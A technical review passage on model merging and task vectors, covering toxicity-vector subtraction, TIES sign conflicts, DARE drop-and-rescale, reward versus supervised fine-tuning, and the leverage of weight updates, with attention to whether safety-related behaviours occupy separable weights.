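*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) gives conditions under which weight disentanglement should appear. It treats each column of a weight matrix as a feature. Two tasks are disentangled if the network's outputs on their inputs depend on separate sets of features and the network responds linearly to weight changes. According to the paper, this rarely holds in practice because different tasks rely on shared features. The paper treats right angles between columns as a by-product of specialised features, not as the cause of disentanglement.

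The paper nevertheless proposes training for right angles, with a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight change apart. With the small CLIP model, this raised the merged model's accuracy from 70.3% to 73.4% and its normalised accuracy from 77.6% to 93.9%. Normalised accuracy rose much more, which can only happen if the separate models got worse. Dividing accuracy by normalised accuracy suggests that the separate models' accuracy fell from roughly 91% to 78%. Much of the apparent drop in interference therefore comes from comparing the merged model with weaker separate models.

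*Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) shows that two weight changes don't interfere if they are at right angles after each direction is weighted by how strongly it appears in the task's inputs. Ordinary right angles are enough only if all directions appear equally and independently in the inputs. This condition isn't met in Case 2, because the second number in task A's input is always minus the first.

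Some recent work still measures interference without any data. *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (2026) uses the average squared distance between the merged change and each task's own change, divided by the squared length of that task's change. The paper calls this measure a proxy, and it can mislead. In the two-weight model, it equals 1 in both Case 1, where the merge is perfect, and Case 2, where the merge loses a task. The measure is highest, at 1.25, in Case 3, where the merge also works.

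### Toxicity in a larger model

The GPT-2 result has not carried over cleanly to larger models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) tests subtraction on Llama-2-7B, which has about ten times as many weights as GPT-2 Large. It measures toxic output with RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen, and uses four control tests of mathematics, reasoning, general knowledge and reading in several languages.

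| Llama-2-7B | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Average of control tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.1 | 51.4 | 35.9 |
| Whole toxicity vector subtracted | 73.1 | 17.3 | 31.5 |
| Unique part subtracted | 32.1 | 5.9 | 34.2 to 34.7 |

Subtracting the whole vector lowered toxicity greatly on one test and slightly on the other. It also damaged the model's general abilities unevenly. The reasoning score fell from 39.0 to 30.1, while the mathematics score stayed at about 14.6.

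Damirchi and colleagues blame a component that the toxicity vector has in common with unrelated task vectors. Any fine-tuning run may strengthen some general abilities along with its target, and subtracting the whole vector weakens those too. Their repair works on one weight matrix at a time:

1. Find the output directions that the toxicity change uses, and those that another model's change uses.
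2. Build a projection for each set, meaning an operation that keeps the part of a vector lying within the set and deletes the rest. Apply one projection after the other.
3. Count a direction as shared if at least 85% of its length survives both projections. This allows for an angle of about 23 degrees between the two sets.
4. Remove the part of the toxicity change that lies along the shared directions. What is left is the unique part.

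For example, suppose the toxicity change affects outputs 1 and 2 of a layer, and a physics model's change affects outputs 1 and 3. Only output 1 remains after both projections. The unique part is the toxicity change's effect on output 2, and subtracting it doesn't affect output 1. The method requires changes that use only some of the available directions, since otherwise everything would count as shared.

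Damirchi and colleagues repeated these steps with seven other public versions of Llama-2, trained on material such as physics, ancient Rome and general instructions. Subtracting the remainder cut the ToxiGen score by 47 points and lowered scores on the control tests by less than two points. They took at least some of the baseline figures from an earlier paper, so the comparison is not exact, because the whole vector and the unique part may come from different training runs.

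The shared part did seem to contain something useful. In CLIP, the component common to two digit-recognition vectors improved traffic-sign recognition more than either vector did alone, while the unique parts had little effect. But what counts as shared depends on which models are compared, and another model might show that some of the unique part is shared too. When Damirchi and colleagues used only two task vectors to find the shared directions, subtraction harmed performance on the control tests most, and the harm shrank as they used more vectors.

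*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an earlier method, from 2024, that removes a common component by subtracting one "redundant" vector from all the task vectors to bring them closer to right angles with each other. Such methods have a limit. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) proves that if two capabilities' directions overlap in their effect on behaviour, no projection can remove the overlap and keep both directions intact. If the overlap is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, for instance, a projection that removes it completely must distort at least one direction by 14% or more.

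### Why a direction is not a store

Successful subtraction shows that moving the weights in a particular direction changes one behaviour a lot and the measured controls only a little. This is useful to an engineer, but it is much weaker than showing that the behaviour has its own weights.

Many directions of weight change should lower toxicity without affecting the control scores. GPT-2 Large has hundreds of millions of weights, so they can change in hundreds of millions of independent directions, and holding a few control scores constant rules out only a few of these. For small edits, a suitable direction exists unless the gradient of toxicity is an exact linear combination of the controls' gradients. That would be true even if every weight affected every behaviour. The more surprising part of Ilharco and colleagues' result is that ordinary fine-tuning found a good direction without using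 the control test. This suggests that pretraining had arranged the weights so that toxicity can be reduced without much damage to prediction in general.

Weight changes can also reduce a behaviour without removing what produces it. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites evidence that DPO training against toxicity leaves in place the weight vectors that promote toxic words and adds small changes throughout the network that bypass them, so the model keeps the capability but uses it less.

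Deleting the vectors labelled toxic may not remove the capability either. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) argues that a model can rebuild toxic content from combinations of the supposedly non-toxic vectors that remain. The same vector can push the output towards toxic or harmless text, depending on the sign of the activation that multiplies it, so labelling individual vectors as toxic makes little sense. A low toxicity score doesn't show whether the capability is missing or only suppressed. To find out, researchers would need to test how easily retraining brings the behaviour back. This is the usual test for unlearning, and subtraction is a simple form of it.

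Failed subtraction is equally hard to interpret. When Damirchi and colleagues subtracted the whole task vector from Llama-2, the ToxiGen score was poor and the model lost reasoning ability. Subtracting only the unique part gave a very different result in the same model, so at least some of the entanglement was in the task vector. The first result alone would have looked like proof that Llama-2 stores toxicity and reasoning together.

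## Sign conflicts between fine-tuned models

Sign conflicts are the easiest kind of clash between two weight changes to count, and TIES merging is a method for resolving them. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) argued in *TIES-Merging* that averaging weight changes loses performance in two ways. It dilutes a change that matters to one model with small, unimportant changes from the others, and it lets changes of opposite sign cancel. Both make the merged change smaller than the one the task needed.

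### TIES step by step

TIES starts from the task vectors of several models with a common base.

1. Trim: keep the largest changes in each task vector, usually the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign: for each weight, add up the remaining changes and take the sign of the total.
3. Merge: average only the changes that have the elected sign, ignoring the zeros.

The method then multiplies the result by a strength λ and adds it to the base model. In this invented example, three models have five weights each, and trimming keeps the three largest changes in each model.

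| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Model B | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Model C | +0.2 | −0.9 | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| A after trimming | +0.4 | +0.2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B after trimming | +0.6 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| C after trimming | +0.2 | −0.9 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Total | +1.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | +0.1 | 0 |
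| TIES result | +0.4 | −0.9 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Plain average | +0.4 | −0.13 | −0.10 | +0.07 | −0.07 |

Only model A changed weight 3 by a large amount. TIES keeps all of that change, while averaging keeps a fifth of it. Two models raised weight 2 and one lowered it, but TIES keeps the decrease because it chooses the sign with the larger total magnitude, not the sign shared by more models.

TIES follows the winning side rather than compromising between the two. Fine-tuning raised weight 2 in models A and B, but the merged model lowers it by 0.9. Averaging also lowers it, but only by 0.13. When one model's changes are much larger than another's, as may happen when a safety-trained model is merged with a specialised one, the smaller changes will lose most of these sign elections.

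### How much the signs matter

Yadav and colleagues tested how much signs matter on eleven language tasks, such as choosing the right ending for a story. For each task they trained a small adapter, of a type called (IA)³, for a model with 3 billion weights. It leaves those weights unchanged and learns multipliers that strengthen or weaken the model's internal signals. The researchers then reversed the sign of each change in a chosen group with a probability that they varied from 0 to 1. Performance was ruined when the group was the largest 20% or 30% of changes, and the damage grew steadily with the probability, but reversing signs among the remaining changes had little effect.

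This test doesn't separate the effect of sign from the effect of size. If the entries of a task vector follow a bell curve, the largest 20% make up about 65% of its squared length. Reversing their signs gives a vector whose cosine with the original is 1 − 2 × 0.65 = −0.3, so it points partly backwards. Reversing the signs of the other 80% instead gives a cosine of +0.3. Large changes clearly need the right sign, but they would probably matter more than small ones under any kind of damage.

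In a second experiment, which is closer to merging, Yadav and colleagues trained one adapter on all eleven tasks together and used its signs instead of the elected ones. They still took the sizes of the changes from the separate adapters.

| Method | Average score, eleven tasks |
|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 71.4 |
| One adapter trained on all tasks | 73.1 |
| Plain averaging | 58.0 |
| Task arithmetic | 63.9 |
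| TIES | 66.4 |
| TIES with signs from the joint adapter | 72.0 |
| TIES with signs from joint training on 32 examples per task | 66.5 |
| The same, but starting from the average of the separate adapters | 67.7 |

Taking the correct signs from the jointly trained adapter closed 5.6 points of the 6.7-point gap between TIES and joint training. This isn't a practical way to merge models, because anyone with that adapter could use it directly, and versions that needed less compute helped little.

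The experiment shows that sign conflicts can hurt performance, but also that most of them were avoidable. The joint adapter has a single sign for each multiplier, and on average it performs slightly better than the separate adapters, so the tasks mostly didn't need opposite signs. The main exception was a test of word meanings, on which joint training scored 61.1 and separate training 71.7. On the other tasks, each separate run seems to have reached one of many sets of changes that work, while the joint run reached a set that works for all of them. A conflict between a safety run and a mathematics run could likewise be an accident of training them separately.

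Yadav and colleagues also removed the steps of TIES one at a time, for the adapters and for T5-base, a small language model in which they had fine-tuned every weight.

| Step removed | T5-base | Adapters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| Trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| Sign election | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| Leaving zeros out of the average | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| Tuning the strength λ | 72.0 | 65.5 |

Removing sign election alone lowered the score by 1.4 points in one case and 1.1 in the other. The two removals that lowered the score most both affect the size of the merged change. Counting the zeros in the average shrinks it, and without tuning, λ stays at 1 even if a larger value would work better.

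The size of the changes also explains why averaging, which adds the task vectors at λ = 0.5 when there are two models, does badly even with so few. For pairs of tasks on T5-large, averaging lost about 10% of the separate models' performance, while task arithmetic lost almost nothing at its best λ values of 0.9 to 1. The signs conflicted equally often with both methods, so the loss came from halving the changes. TIES did about as well as task arithmetic for pairs, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks.

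### How many conflicts chance would produce

A conflict rate means little without a baseline. Suppose n models change every weight and each sign is an independent coin toss. All n signs agree with probability 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, so the expected share of weights with a conflict is 1 − 2^(1−n).

TIES counts sign conflicts after trimming. If each of n models keeps a random 20% of its changes, and positive and negative changes are equally likely, then a model's change at any given weight is positive with probability 0.1, negative with probability 0.1 and zero otherwise. The probability that no model has a negative change is 0.9ⁿ, and the probability that no model has a positive change is the same. The probability that every change is zero is 0.8ⁿ. A conflict requires at least one positive and one negative change, so the expected conflict rate is 1 − 2(0.9ⁿ) + 0.8ⁿ.

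| Number of models | All weights kept | Random 20% kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2% |
| 3 | 75% | 5% |
| 5 | 94% | 15% |
| 8 | 99% | 31% |
| 11 | 99.9% | 46% |

Yadav and colleagues plotted the rate of sign conflicts after trimming for two to eleven models. They noted that conflicts appear even with two models and become more common as more are added. Chance alone would raise the rate from 2% to 46% over that range, so the increase isn't evidence that the tasks push parameters in opposite directions.

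The baseline also depends on whether the models' largest changes are to the same weights. If every run made its largest changes to the same 20% of the weights, random signs would give a conflict rate of 10% for two models and 20% for eleven. A pair may therefore have a rate above 2% because both models changed many of the same weights, even if their signs differ no more often than chance.

In an appendix to the TIES paper, Yadav and colleagues compared ten public copies of BERT, an early language model, that different people had fine-tuned for the same task, and repeated this for three tasks. Copies trained on the same task conflicted about as often as models trained on different tasks. This finding limits what sign conflicts can show about storage more than any other. Yadav and colleagues suspect that a network has many more weights than it needs, so several subsets of weights could do the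 same job and different runs can push the same weight in different directions.

With less trimming, almost 80% of weights had a sign conflict among ten copies fine-tuned on the same task. If signs were random, the rate for ten untrimmed models would be 99.8%, so these runs agreed more than chance would predict. A moderate similarity would be enough to explain this. If the values in ten vectors are normally distributed and every pair of vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.5, all ten signs agree at 2/11 of the weights, a conflict rate of 82%. Weights that some of the runs never changed would also lower the rate.

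The cosine between two models' vectors gives a more exact baseline for that pair. Two vectors with normally distributed entries and cosine c should agree in sign on a share 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π of their weights, which is 53% for a cosine of 0.1 and 67% for 0.5. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) applies this formula to fine-tuned copies of one model. Pairs of copies agreed in sign on 66.5% of the weights that both had changed, close to the 65.0% their cosines predict, so the agreement is weak evidence of cooperation between the tasks. Among weights in the top 20% of both models, about 12% had conflicting signs.

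The paper attributes the agreement to measuring the changes as differences from a shared earlier version of the model. If a weight happened to be unusually high in that version, it would probably be lower in both specialists, so both differences would be negative. Any measurement from a shared reference model can produce agreement in this way.

The formula also shows that the conflict rate may add little information beyond the cosine. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* reports cosines between 0.06 and 0.10 for its specialists, and from these the formula predicts that 52% to 53% of shared weights agree in sign. The observed figure was 51.9%.

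### Conflicts and lost performance

If sign conflicts caused most interference, pairs of models with more conflicts should lose more when merged. Cao and colleagues found only weak correlations between the two across all 28 pairs of eight models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-3B, merged with five methods. The p-values for the conflict rate ranged from 0.38 to 0.88, and cosine similarity had no significant correlation with the loss either. The p-values for the distance between the models' internal activity were 0.006 or less under every method except DARE. With only 28 pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be significant, so a weak link with sign conflicts could still exist.

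The link may be weak because a conflict rate ignores the size of the changes. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a coherence ratio, which for two changes to one weight is (τ₁ + τ₂)² / 2(τ₁² + τ₂²). Changes of +0.5 and −0.5 give 0 because they cancel completely. Changes of +0.5 and −0.01 give 0.48, close to the 0.5 that would result if the second model had left the weight unchanged. A conflict rate counts both cases equally. However, when averaged over whole layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio and the rate of sign agreement had a correlation of 0.998, so ignoring size may matter less in practice than these examples suggest.

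Zhou and colleagues found that mostly the same measures predict merging success for TIES and task arithmetic, while averaging and DARE form a separate group. Since task arithmetic doesn't resolve sign conflicts, this suggests that resolving them doesn't greatly change which pairs of models merge well.

Models trained by reinforcement learning provide some clear counterexamples. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) merged public models that had been rewarded for correct answers in mathematics or for working code. The table compares two of these merges with the specialists from *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. The conflict rates for Wu and colleagues' models are the share of all weights that conflict divided by the share that both runs changed.

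| Models merged | Conflicts among shared weights | Result of merging |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-trained specialists (*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*) | 48% | Similar to joint training |
| Two mathematics models, 7 billion weights (Wu and colleagues) | 49% | 55.0% on the MATH test with TIES, against 72.5% and 80.1% separately |
| Mathematics and code models, 1.5 billion weights (Wu and colleagues) | 10% | 16.5% on a coding test with TIES, against 32.9% and 36.6% separately |

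The first two merges have the same conflict rate but opposite results. The third has conflicts in only 1.9% of all weights but loses more than half of its coding ability. The two mathematics models again show that training runs with the same aim can disagree in sign as often as they would by chance.

Cancellation can't fully explain these losses. If the changes in the two mathematics models had cancelled out, the result would have been the base model, which scored 71.5% on MATH, but the TIES merge scored 16 points lower. In the third merge, both original models could write code, so the loss didn't come from mathematics displacing a skill that only one of them had.

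Still, some of Wu and colleagues' results suggest that conflicts do matter. Their method resolves each conflict by keeping the change from the model whose predictions are more sensitive to that weight. This rule, along with further adjustments to the merged change, raised the coding score to 30.9%. Removing the rule lowered the MATH score for the two 7-billion-weight models from 70.8% to 63.5%. A small number of conflicting weights may therefore considerably reduce a merged model's performance.

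They also found that pairs with more sign conflicts were harder to merge, although in their smaller mathematics models most of the loss appeared with hardly any conflicts. Averaging lowered MATH scores by 10.6 points for a pair with conflicts at 0.56% of weights, and by 12.8 and 16.9 points for pairs with conflicts at about 6.5% and 6.8% of weights.

### Interference as a fall from a narrow minimum

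Lee, Jung and Baik (2025), in *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning*, explain interference by the shape of the loss around the fine-tuned weights, without giving signs a special role. Fine-tuning ends at weights where the loss for its task is low, and merging moves the model away from them. This does little harm if the loss is nearly flat around those weights, but the model loses its ability to do the task if the loss rises steeply.

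Near the end of training the gradient is close to zero, so a small change ε in the weights raises the loss by about ½εᵀHε, where H describes how sharply the loss curves. Adding both task vectors at full strength makes ε the other task's vector. Reversing all its signs turns every conflict into an agreement and vice versa, but on this account the loss rises by about the same amount, because ½εᵀHε is the same for ε and −ε.

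When the two vectors are averaged instead of added, ε is half the difference between them. If both models raised a weight by 0.2, averaging leaves it where each model had it, but if one raised it by 0.2 and the other lowered it by 0.2, averaging moves it 0.2 from both models' values. Adding the changes moves it 0.2 from both models' values in either case, because changes that agree overshoot and opposite changes cancel. For small changes, sign conflicts should therefore harm averages more than sums.

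Lee and colleagues tested their account by fine-tuning with sharpness-aware training. At each step, this method moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss most, then adjusts them to lower the loss at that worse point. This favours weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. They fine-tuned two versions of CLIP on eight image tasks and merged the resulting models.

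| Merging method | B/32, ordinary | B/32, sharpness-aware | B/16, ordinary | B/16, sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 65.7% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 71.8% |
| Task arithmetic | 68.2% | 69.5% | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| TIES | 74.6% | 75.5% | 77.9% | 80.1% |

The gains seem to come from reduced interference rather than from better separate models. For TIES on the B/16 version, dividing accuracy by normalised accuracy suggests the separate models scored about 93% with either kind of training.

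Each training run used only its own task's data, so it could not match its signs to those of the other tasks. Some interference must therefore depend on how fragile each model is, regardless of the other model's signs, though this may be the smaller part. On the B/32 version, switching from task arithmetic to TIES with ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy by 6.3 points, while keeping task arithmetic and switching to sharpness-aware training raised it by 1.2. On B/16 the gains were closer, at 4.5 and 3.4 points.

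### Reward training and supervised training

How a model learns a task also affects how well it merges. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. They merged the models in pairs and averaged each task's score over its pairings. This table shows the drop in score relative to the separate models after merging with TIES, and the length (norm) of the weight changes for the three tasks where they report it.

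| Task | Loss, supervised | Loss, reward-trained | Length of change, supervised | Length of change, reward-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8.3% | 2.0% | 6.50 | 0.78 |
| Code | 4.1% | 2.0% | 7.75 | 0.71 |
| Following instructions | 25% | 0% | 4.83 | 0.64 |
| Logic puzzles | 58% | 24% | – | – |
| Ranking search results | 2.7% | 4.7% | – | – |
| Average | 19% | 7.1% | – | – |

The 19% figure may be too low, since the supervised models' separate scores imply an average loss of 23%. The advantage of reward training held for two other reinforcement learning algorithms and for base models with 3 billion and 24 billion weights. Reward-trained models also had fewer sign conflicts, especially among their largest weight changes.

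On mathematics, the weight change from supervised training was more than eight times as long as the one from reinforcement learning. Part of the difference arises because supervised training uses answers from a fixed dataset, which may be quite unlike what the model would write, whereas reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers. When Ren and colleagues ran supervised training on correct answers the model had written, the length of the mathematics weight change fell from 6.50 to 2.36.

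The reward rule explains some of the rest. Ren and colleagues mainly used GRPO, which generates several answers to each question and measures how far each answer's reward is from the group's average, in standard deviations. It makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to this difference. If a model answers correctly with probability p, the average size of the difference is 2√(p(1 − p)). This is 1 when the model is right half the time, 0.6 at 90% and 0.2 at 99%, so training slows down as the model answers correctly more often. Supervised training has no such factor, although its gradients also tend to shrink as the model learns to reproduce the examples.

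Smaller changes should merge better even if their signs conflict just as often. Ren and colleagues measure conflict partly by a "conflict norm", which multiplies the two models' changes at each weight and combines the negative products. Shrinking both models' changes lowers the norm without altering any signs. For mathematics combined with code, the difference in the task vectors' lengths alone would make the norm about 91 times smaller for the reward-trained pair. The interaction term in the expansion for two task vectors shrinks by the same factor. A low conflict norm is therefore not evidence that reward training puts the two skills in more compatible places.

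The plain conflict rate doesn't have this problem, because multiplying a vector by a positive number doesn't change its signs. But rounding can lower the rate when changes are small. Developers often store weights with only a few significant digits, so a tiny change may not alter the stored value. In the 7-billion-weight mathematics models that Wu and colleagues examined, reward training left 47% to 86% of the weights unchanged, while supervised training from the same base left 3% to 22% unchanged. If two runs each change a random 20% of weights, with random signs, they will conflict at 2% of all weights. If each changes 90%, they will conflict at about 40%. However, rounding can't explain Ren and colleagues' result for the largest changes, because those are too large to be rounded away.

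The comparison between the two kinds of training isn't entirely fair either. The supervised runs used a learning rate five times as high, which would tend to produce larger parameter changes. More importantly, Ren and colleagues gave the model some supervised training in mathematics, code and following instructions before starting reinforcement learning. The reward-trained models therefore already had some of these three skills, which made merging less likely to destroy them. On the two tasks without this preparation, merging hurt the reward-trained models much less than the supervised ones on logic puzzles, but more on ranking.

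Wu and colleagues concluded the opposite, that reward-trained models merge worse than supervised ones. With TIES, their reward-trained pair of 7-billion-weight mathematics models scored 21 points below the average of the two separate models on MATH, while a supervised pair scored 13 points above its own average. Part of that gain arose because one supervised model scored only 45.5% by itself, which lowered the pair's average. The merged supervised model scored 71.1%, no better than the base model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it beat the base model and both of the models merged to make it. Different teams had trained these public models with different data and settings, whereas Ren and colleagues trained their own. Neither study shows that reinforcement learning itself makes models easier or harder to merge.

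Both studies show that the number of conflicts depends on how people train the models as well as on what the models learn. This makes it harder to infer from conflicts how a network stores values, because developers often train values and capabilities by different methods. For example, a safety run might use supervised examples of refusals, and a mathematics run might use rewards for correct answers. A low conflict rate between them could simply reflect how few weights the mathematics run changed. A fairer comparison would use two safety runs and two mathematics runs, all with the same training method and weight changes of similar size. If the safety runs conflicted with the mathematics runs no more often than with each other, the conflicts would not be evidence that the value and the skill compete for the same weights.

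## Why most of a weight change can be dropped

Counting sign conflicts is most useful if the change at each weight matters. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that most of these changes can be dropped. They deleted a random 90% of the entries in a fine-tuned model's task vector and scaled up the rest, and the model did its task about as well as before. TIES also discards most entries, but it discards the smallest ones instead of choosing at random.

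### Drop and rescale

The method is DARE (short for "drop and rescale"), which has two steps:

1. Set each entry of the task vector to zero at random, keeping a share p.
2. Divide the remaining entries by p. If a tenth remain, each becomes ten times as large.

Yu and colleagues use p for the share dropped, so in their paper the factor is 1/(1 − p) instead of 1/p.

In a linear layer's output, each change's contribution survives with probability p and is then 1/p times as large, so on average it is p × 1/p = 1 times the original. Suppose a layer has four inputs, all equal to 1, and fine-tuning changed their weights by +0.02, +0.04, −0.01 and +0.03. The output rises by 0.08. If exactly two of the changes survive and double, there are six equally likely results:

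| Changes kept | Rise in output |
|---|---|
| +0.02 and +0.04 | 0.12 |
| +0.02 and −0.01 | 0.02 |
| +0.02 and +0.03 | 0.10 |
| +0.04 and −0.01 | 0.06 |
| +0.04 and +0.03 | 0.14 |
| −0.01 and +0.03 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.08 |

DARE is exact only on average, and an engineer applies it only once, so the result will have some error. It still works in practice because real layers have thousands of inputs, so the errors partly cancel. If 4,000 inputs each contribute the same small amount and a tenth of them are kept, the number kept is typically 400 give or take 19, an error of about 5%. If 1% are kept, the number is typically 40 give or take 6, an error of about 16%.

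Yu and colleagues could usually drop 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%. They could drop more from larger models. The 70-billion-weight version of WizardMath, a model fine-tuned on mathematics, still worked with 99% dropped, while the versions with 7 and 13 billion weights failed. Enlarging the remaining changes was essential. With 90% dropped, the internal activity of the 7-billion-weight version had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original in every layer, but only about 0.68 without enlargement. Keeping the largest changes instead of a random selection usually gave worse results, especially at high drop rates, so the many small changes must matter together.

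### When it fails

DARE fails when the weight changes are large. WizardCoder-Python-13B was fine-tuned from Code Llama, which is Llama 2 with much more training on code. When Yu and colleagues measured WizardCoder's changes from Llama 2 instead of Code Llama and dropped only 10% of them, its score on a coding test fell from 63.4% to zero. The changes from Llama 2 were often above 0.01, while those from Code Llama were mostly below 0.0002. The finished model is the same in both cases, so how redundant its changes look depends on which starting model they are measured from.

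Dropping the base model's own weights does far more damage. When Yu and colleagues set 10% of WizardMath-13B's fine-tuned weights to zero, instead of 10% of the changes from fine-tuning, its score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 64.2% to 0.4%. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly unlocks abilities the model already had from pretraining. If this is also true of refusal, DARE's results would show only that the adjustment that triggers refusal is redundant.

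Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, explained the failures by the actual error in a layer's output, not the average error, which is zero. The actual error grows with the enlargement factor and with the size of the changes. When they dropped 99% of the changes in a fine-tuned BERT model, its score for judging whether sentences are grammatical fell from 56.2 to 4.3. Enlarging the remaining changes by less than the usual factor of 100 raised the score to 49.0. The smaller factor makes the average output slightly too small but greatly reduces the random error. Training that kept the changes small from the start gave a higher score, 57.2.

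### No unique set of weights

Suppose an engineer randomly divides a task vector's entries into ten equal groups. Where DARE works at a 90% drop rate, any one group is enough to reproduce the behaviour if its entries are multiplied by ten. No particular group is necessary, so there is no unique set of weights that stores the behaviour. In the original fine-tuned model, each group supplies only about a tenth of the effect, so the behaviour is spread over all ten.

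Training experiments also suggest that most weights don't need to change. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained a random 1% of a model's weights with rewards for correct answers and froze the rest. They repeated this with 20 random selections in small Qwen2.5 models, on mathematics and on sorting names. Nearly all the selections matched or beat training every weight, although any two had in common only about 0.5% of the weights found in either, the overlap expected by chance. Performance collapsed only when fewer than about 0.01% of the weights were trainable.

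Adewuyi and colleagues argue that this works because the model's behaviour can change in far fewer ways than its weights can. For the sorting task, they estimate that about 44 directions in weight space account for nearly all of the effect on the output. Millions of randomly chosen weights can together move the model along those 44 directions. They trained the 1% with a learning rate 100 times higher than for full training, so each weight could move further, much as DARE enlarges the changes it keeps.

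None of these tasks involves a value. But if safety training is similarly redundant, a search could find a small set of weights that is sufficient for refusal even though many other sets would work too. Researchers would need to compare the set they found with random sets of the same size.

### Fewer conflicts without less interference

Yu and colleagues also used DARE before merging, hoping that sparser changes would interfere less. It does remove most sign conflicts. If two task vectors conflict at half of all weights and DARE keeps a random tenth of each vector's entries, they then conflict at 0.5% of weights.

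If conflicts were the main cause of interference, dropping most of each weight change before merging should improve the results greatly. But for small language models, the average gains from doing this with DARE ranged from −0.03% to 0.84% across five merging methods. Some merges of 13-billion-weight models gained more. A TIES merge of an instruction-following model and a coding model scored zero on one coding test, and DARE raised this to 18%, though the instruction-following model alone scored 37%. Yu and colleagues suggest that DARE helps TIES because TIES's trimming then removes mostly entries that are already zero.

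The small gains make sense because DARE leaves the average output of each linear layer unchanged in a merged model too. If one model's change disturbs another's task, the part that DARE keeps and scales up disturbs it just as much on average, even though the two models' changes now rarely affect the same weight.

### Leverage

A long weight change can affect a model's behaviour less than a short one. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured how much a model's output changes per unit of weight change, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far apart two sets of predictions are. For a small weight change Δ, the divergence between the changed and unchanged model is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where the Fisher matrix F describes how strongly the predictions respond to each combination of weight changes. Leverage is this divergence divided by its average for random changes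 of the same length from the same starting model. A leverage of 1 means that training affected the output no more than a random change of the same length would on average.

The table gives results for Olmo-3-7B, Tülu-3-8B and Zephyr-7B, three openly released model families, on a mixture of web, chat, mathematics and code text.

| Training stage | Length of change, relative to the weights | Leverage |
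|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | 37–38% | 0.78–0.95 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.04–0.14% | 378–22,570 |

Divergence grows with the square of a weight change's length, so a random change would need to be about 150 times as long as Tülu 3's preference change to move the output as far. The factor for supervised fine-tuning is about 2.3. Shiromani attributes the pretraining figure to random fluctuations that accumulate over hundreds of thousands of steps until they dominate the difference between two checkpoints.

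Developers often use preference training to shape values such as helpfulness and harmlessness. These results suggest that it can change a model's behaviour noticeably while moving the weight vector by only about a thousandth of its length. The size of a weight change is therefore a poor guide to how much a model's values have changed. When TIES merges such a small change with larger ones, it is also likely to choose the sign of the larger changes for most of the weights where they conflict.

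High leverage isn't specific to values, though. Olmo 3's reward training on mathematics had a leverage of 710, nearly twice that of Zephyr's preference training. Leverage also falls as training moves the weights further, which accounts for much of the spread in the table. When Shiromani trained a small Qwen model with preference training and with supervised fine-tuning, and compared them at the same distance, about 0.1% of the weights' length, preference training had only two to four times the leverage. Leverage depends on the training recipe as well. Two versions of preference training from the same starting model, compared at the same distance, had leverages of about 1,490 and 270, mainly because they used different loss functions and batch sizes.

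High leverage also doesn't mean a large total effect. In Olmo 3's Instruct model, the supervised change was about 180 times as long as the preference change. Multiplying leverage by squared length suggests that the supervised change moved the output about 30 times as much in total, assuming that random changes matter equally at both starting points. The estimate is rough because the formula is accurate only for small changes.

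### Randomising the signs

Shiromani ran a control directly relevant to sign conflicts. It keeps the size and position of every entry in the task vector but randomizes its sign. The sign-structure ratio is the effect of the real change divided by the average effect of these randomized versions.

In the earlier example, an output adds up 4,000 inputs, and fine-tuning changes each input's contribution by +1 or −1. If all the changes are positive, their total is 4,000 and its square is 16 million. With random signs, the squared total would average 4,000, so the ratio of the actual square to the random average is 4,000. If 2,100 changes are positive and 1,900 are negative, the total is 200, its square is 40,000 and the ratio is 10. The individual changes are the same size in both cases, and the ratio differs only because of their signs.

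In the released models, the ratio was about 3 for supervised fine-tuning, 264 to 1,226 for reward training, and 489 to 9,844 for preference training. Most of the leverage therefore comes from the joint pattern of signs, and little from which weights changed or by how much. For example, the preference change in the small model OLMo-2-1B had a leverage of 1,452, and scrambling its signs reduced its effect on the output about a thousandfold, to roughly that of random noise.

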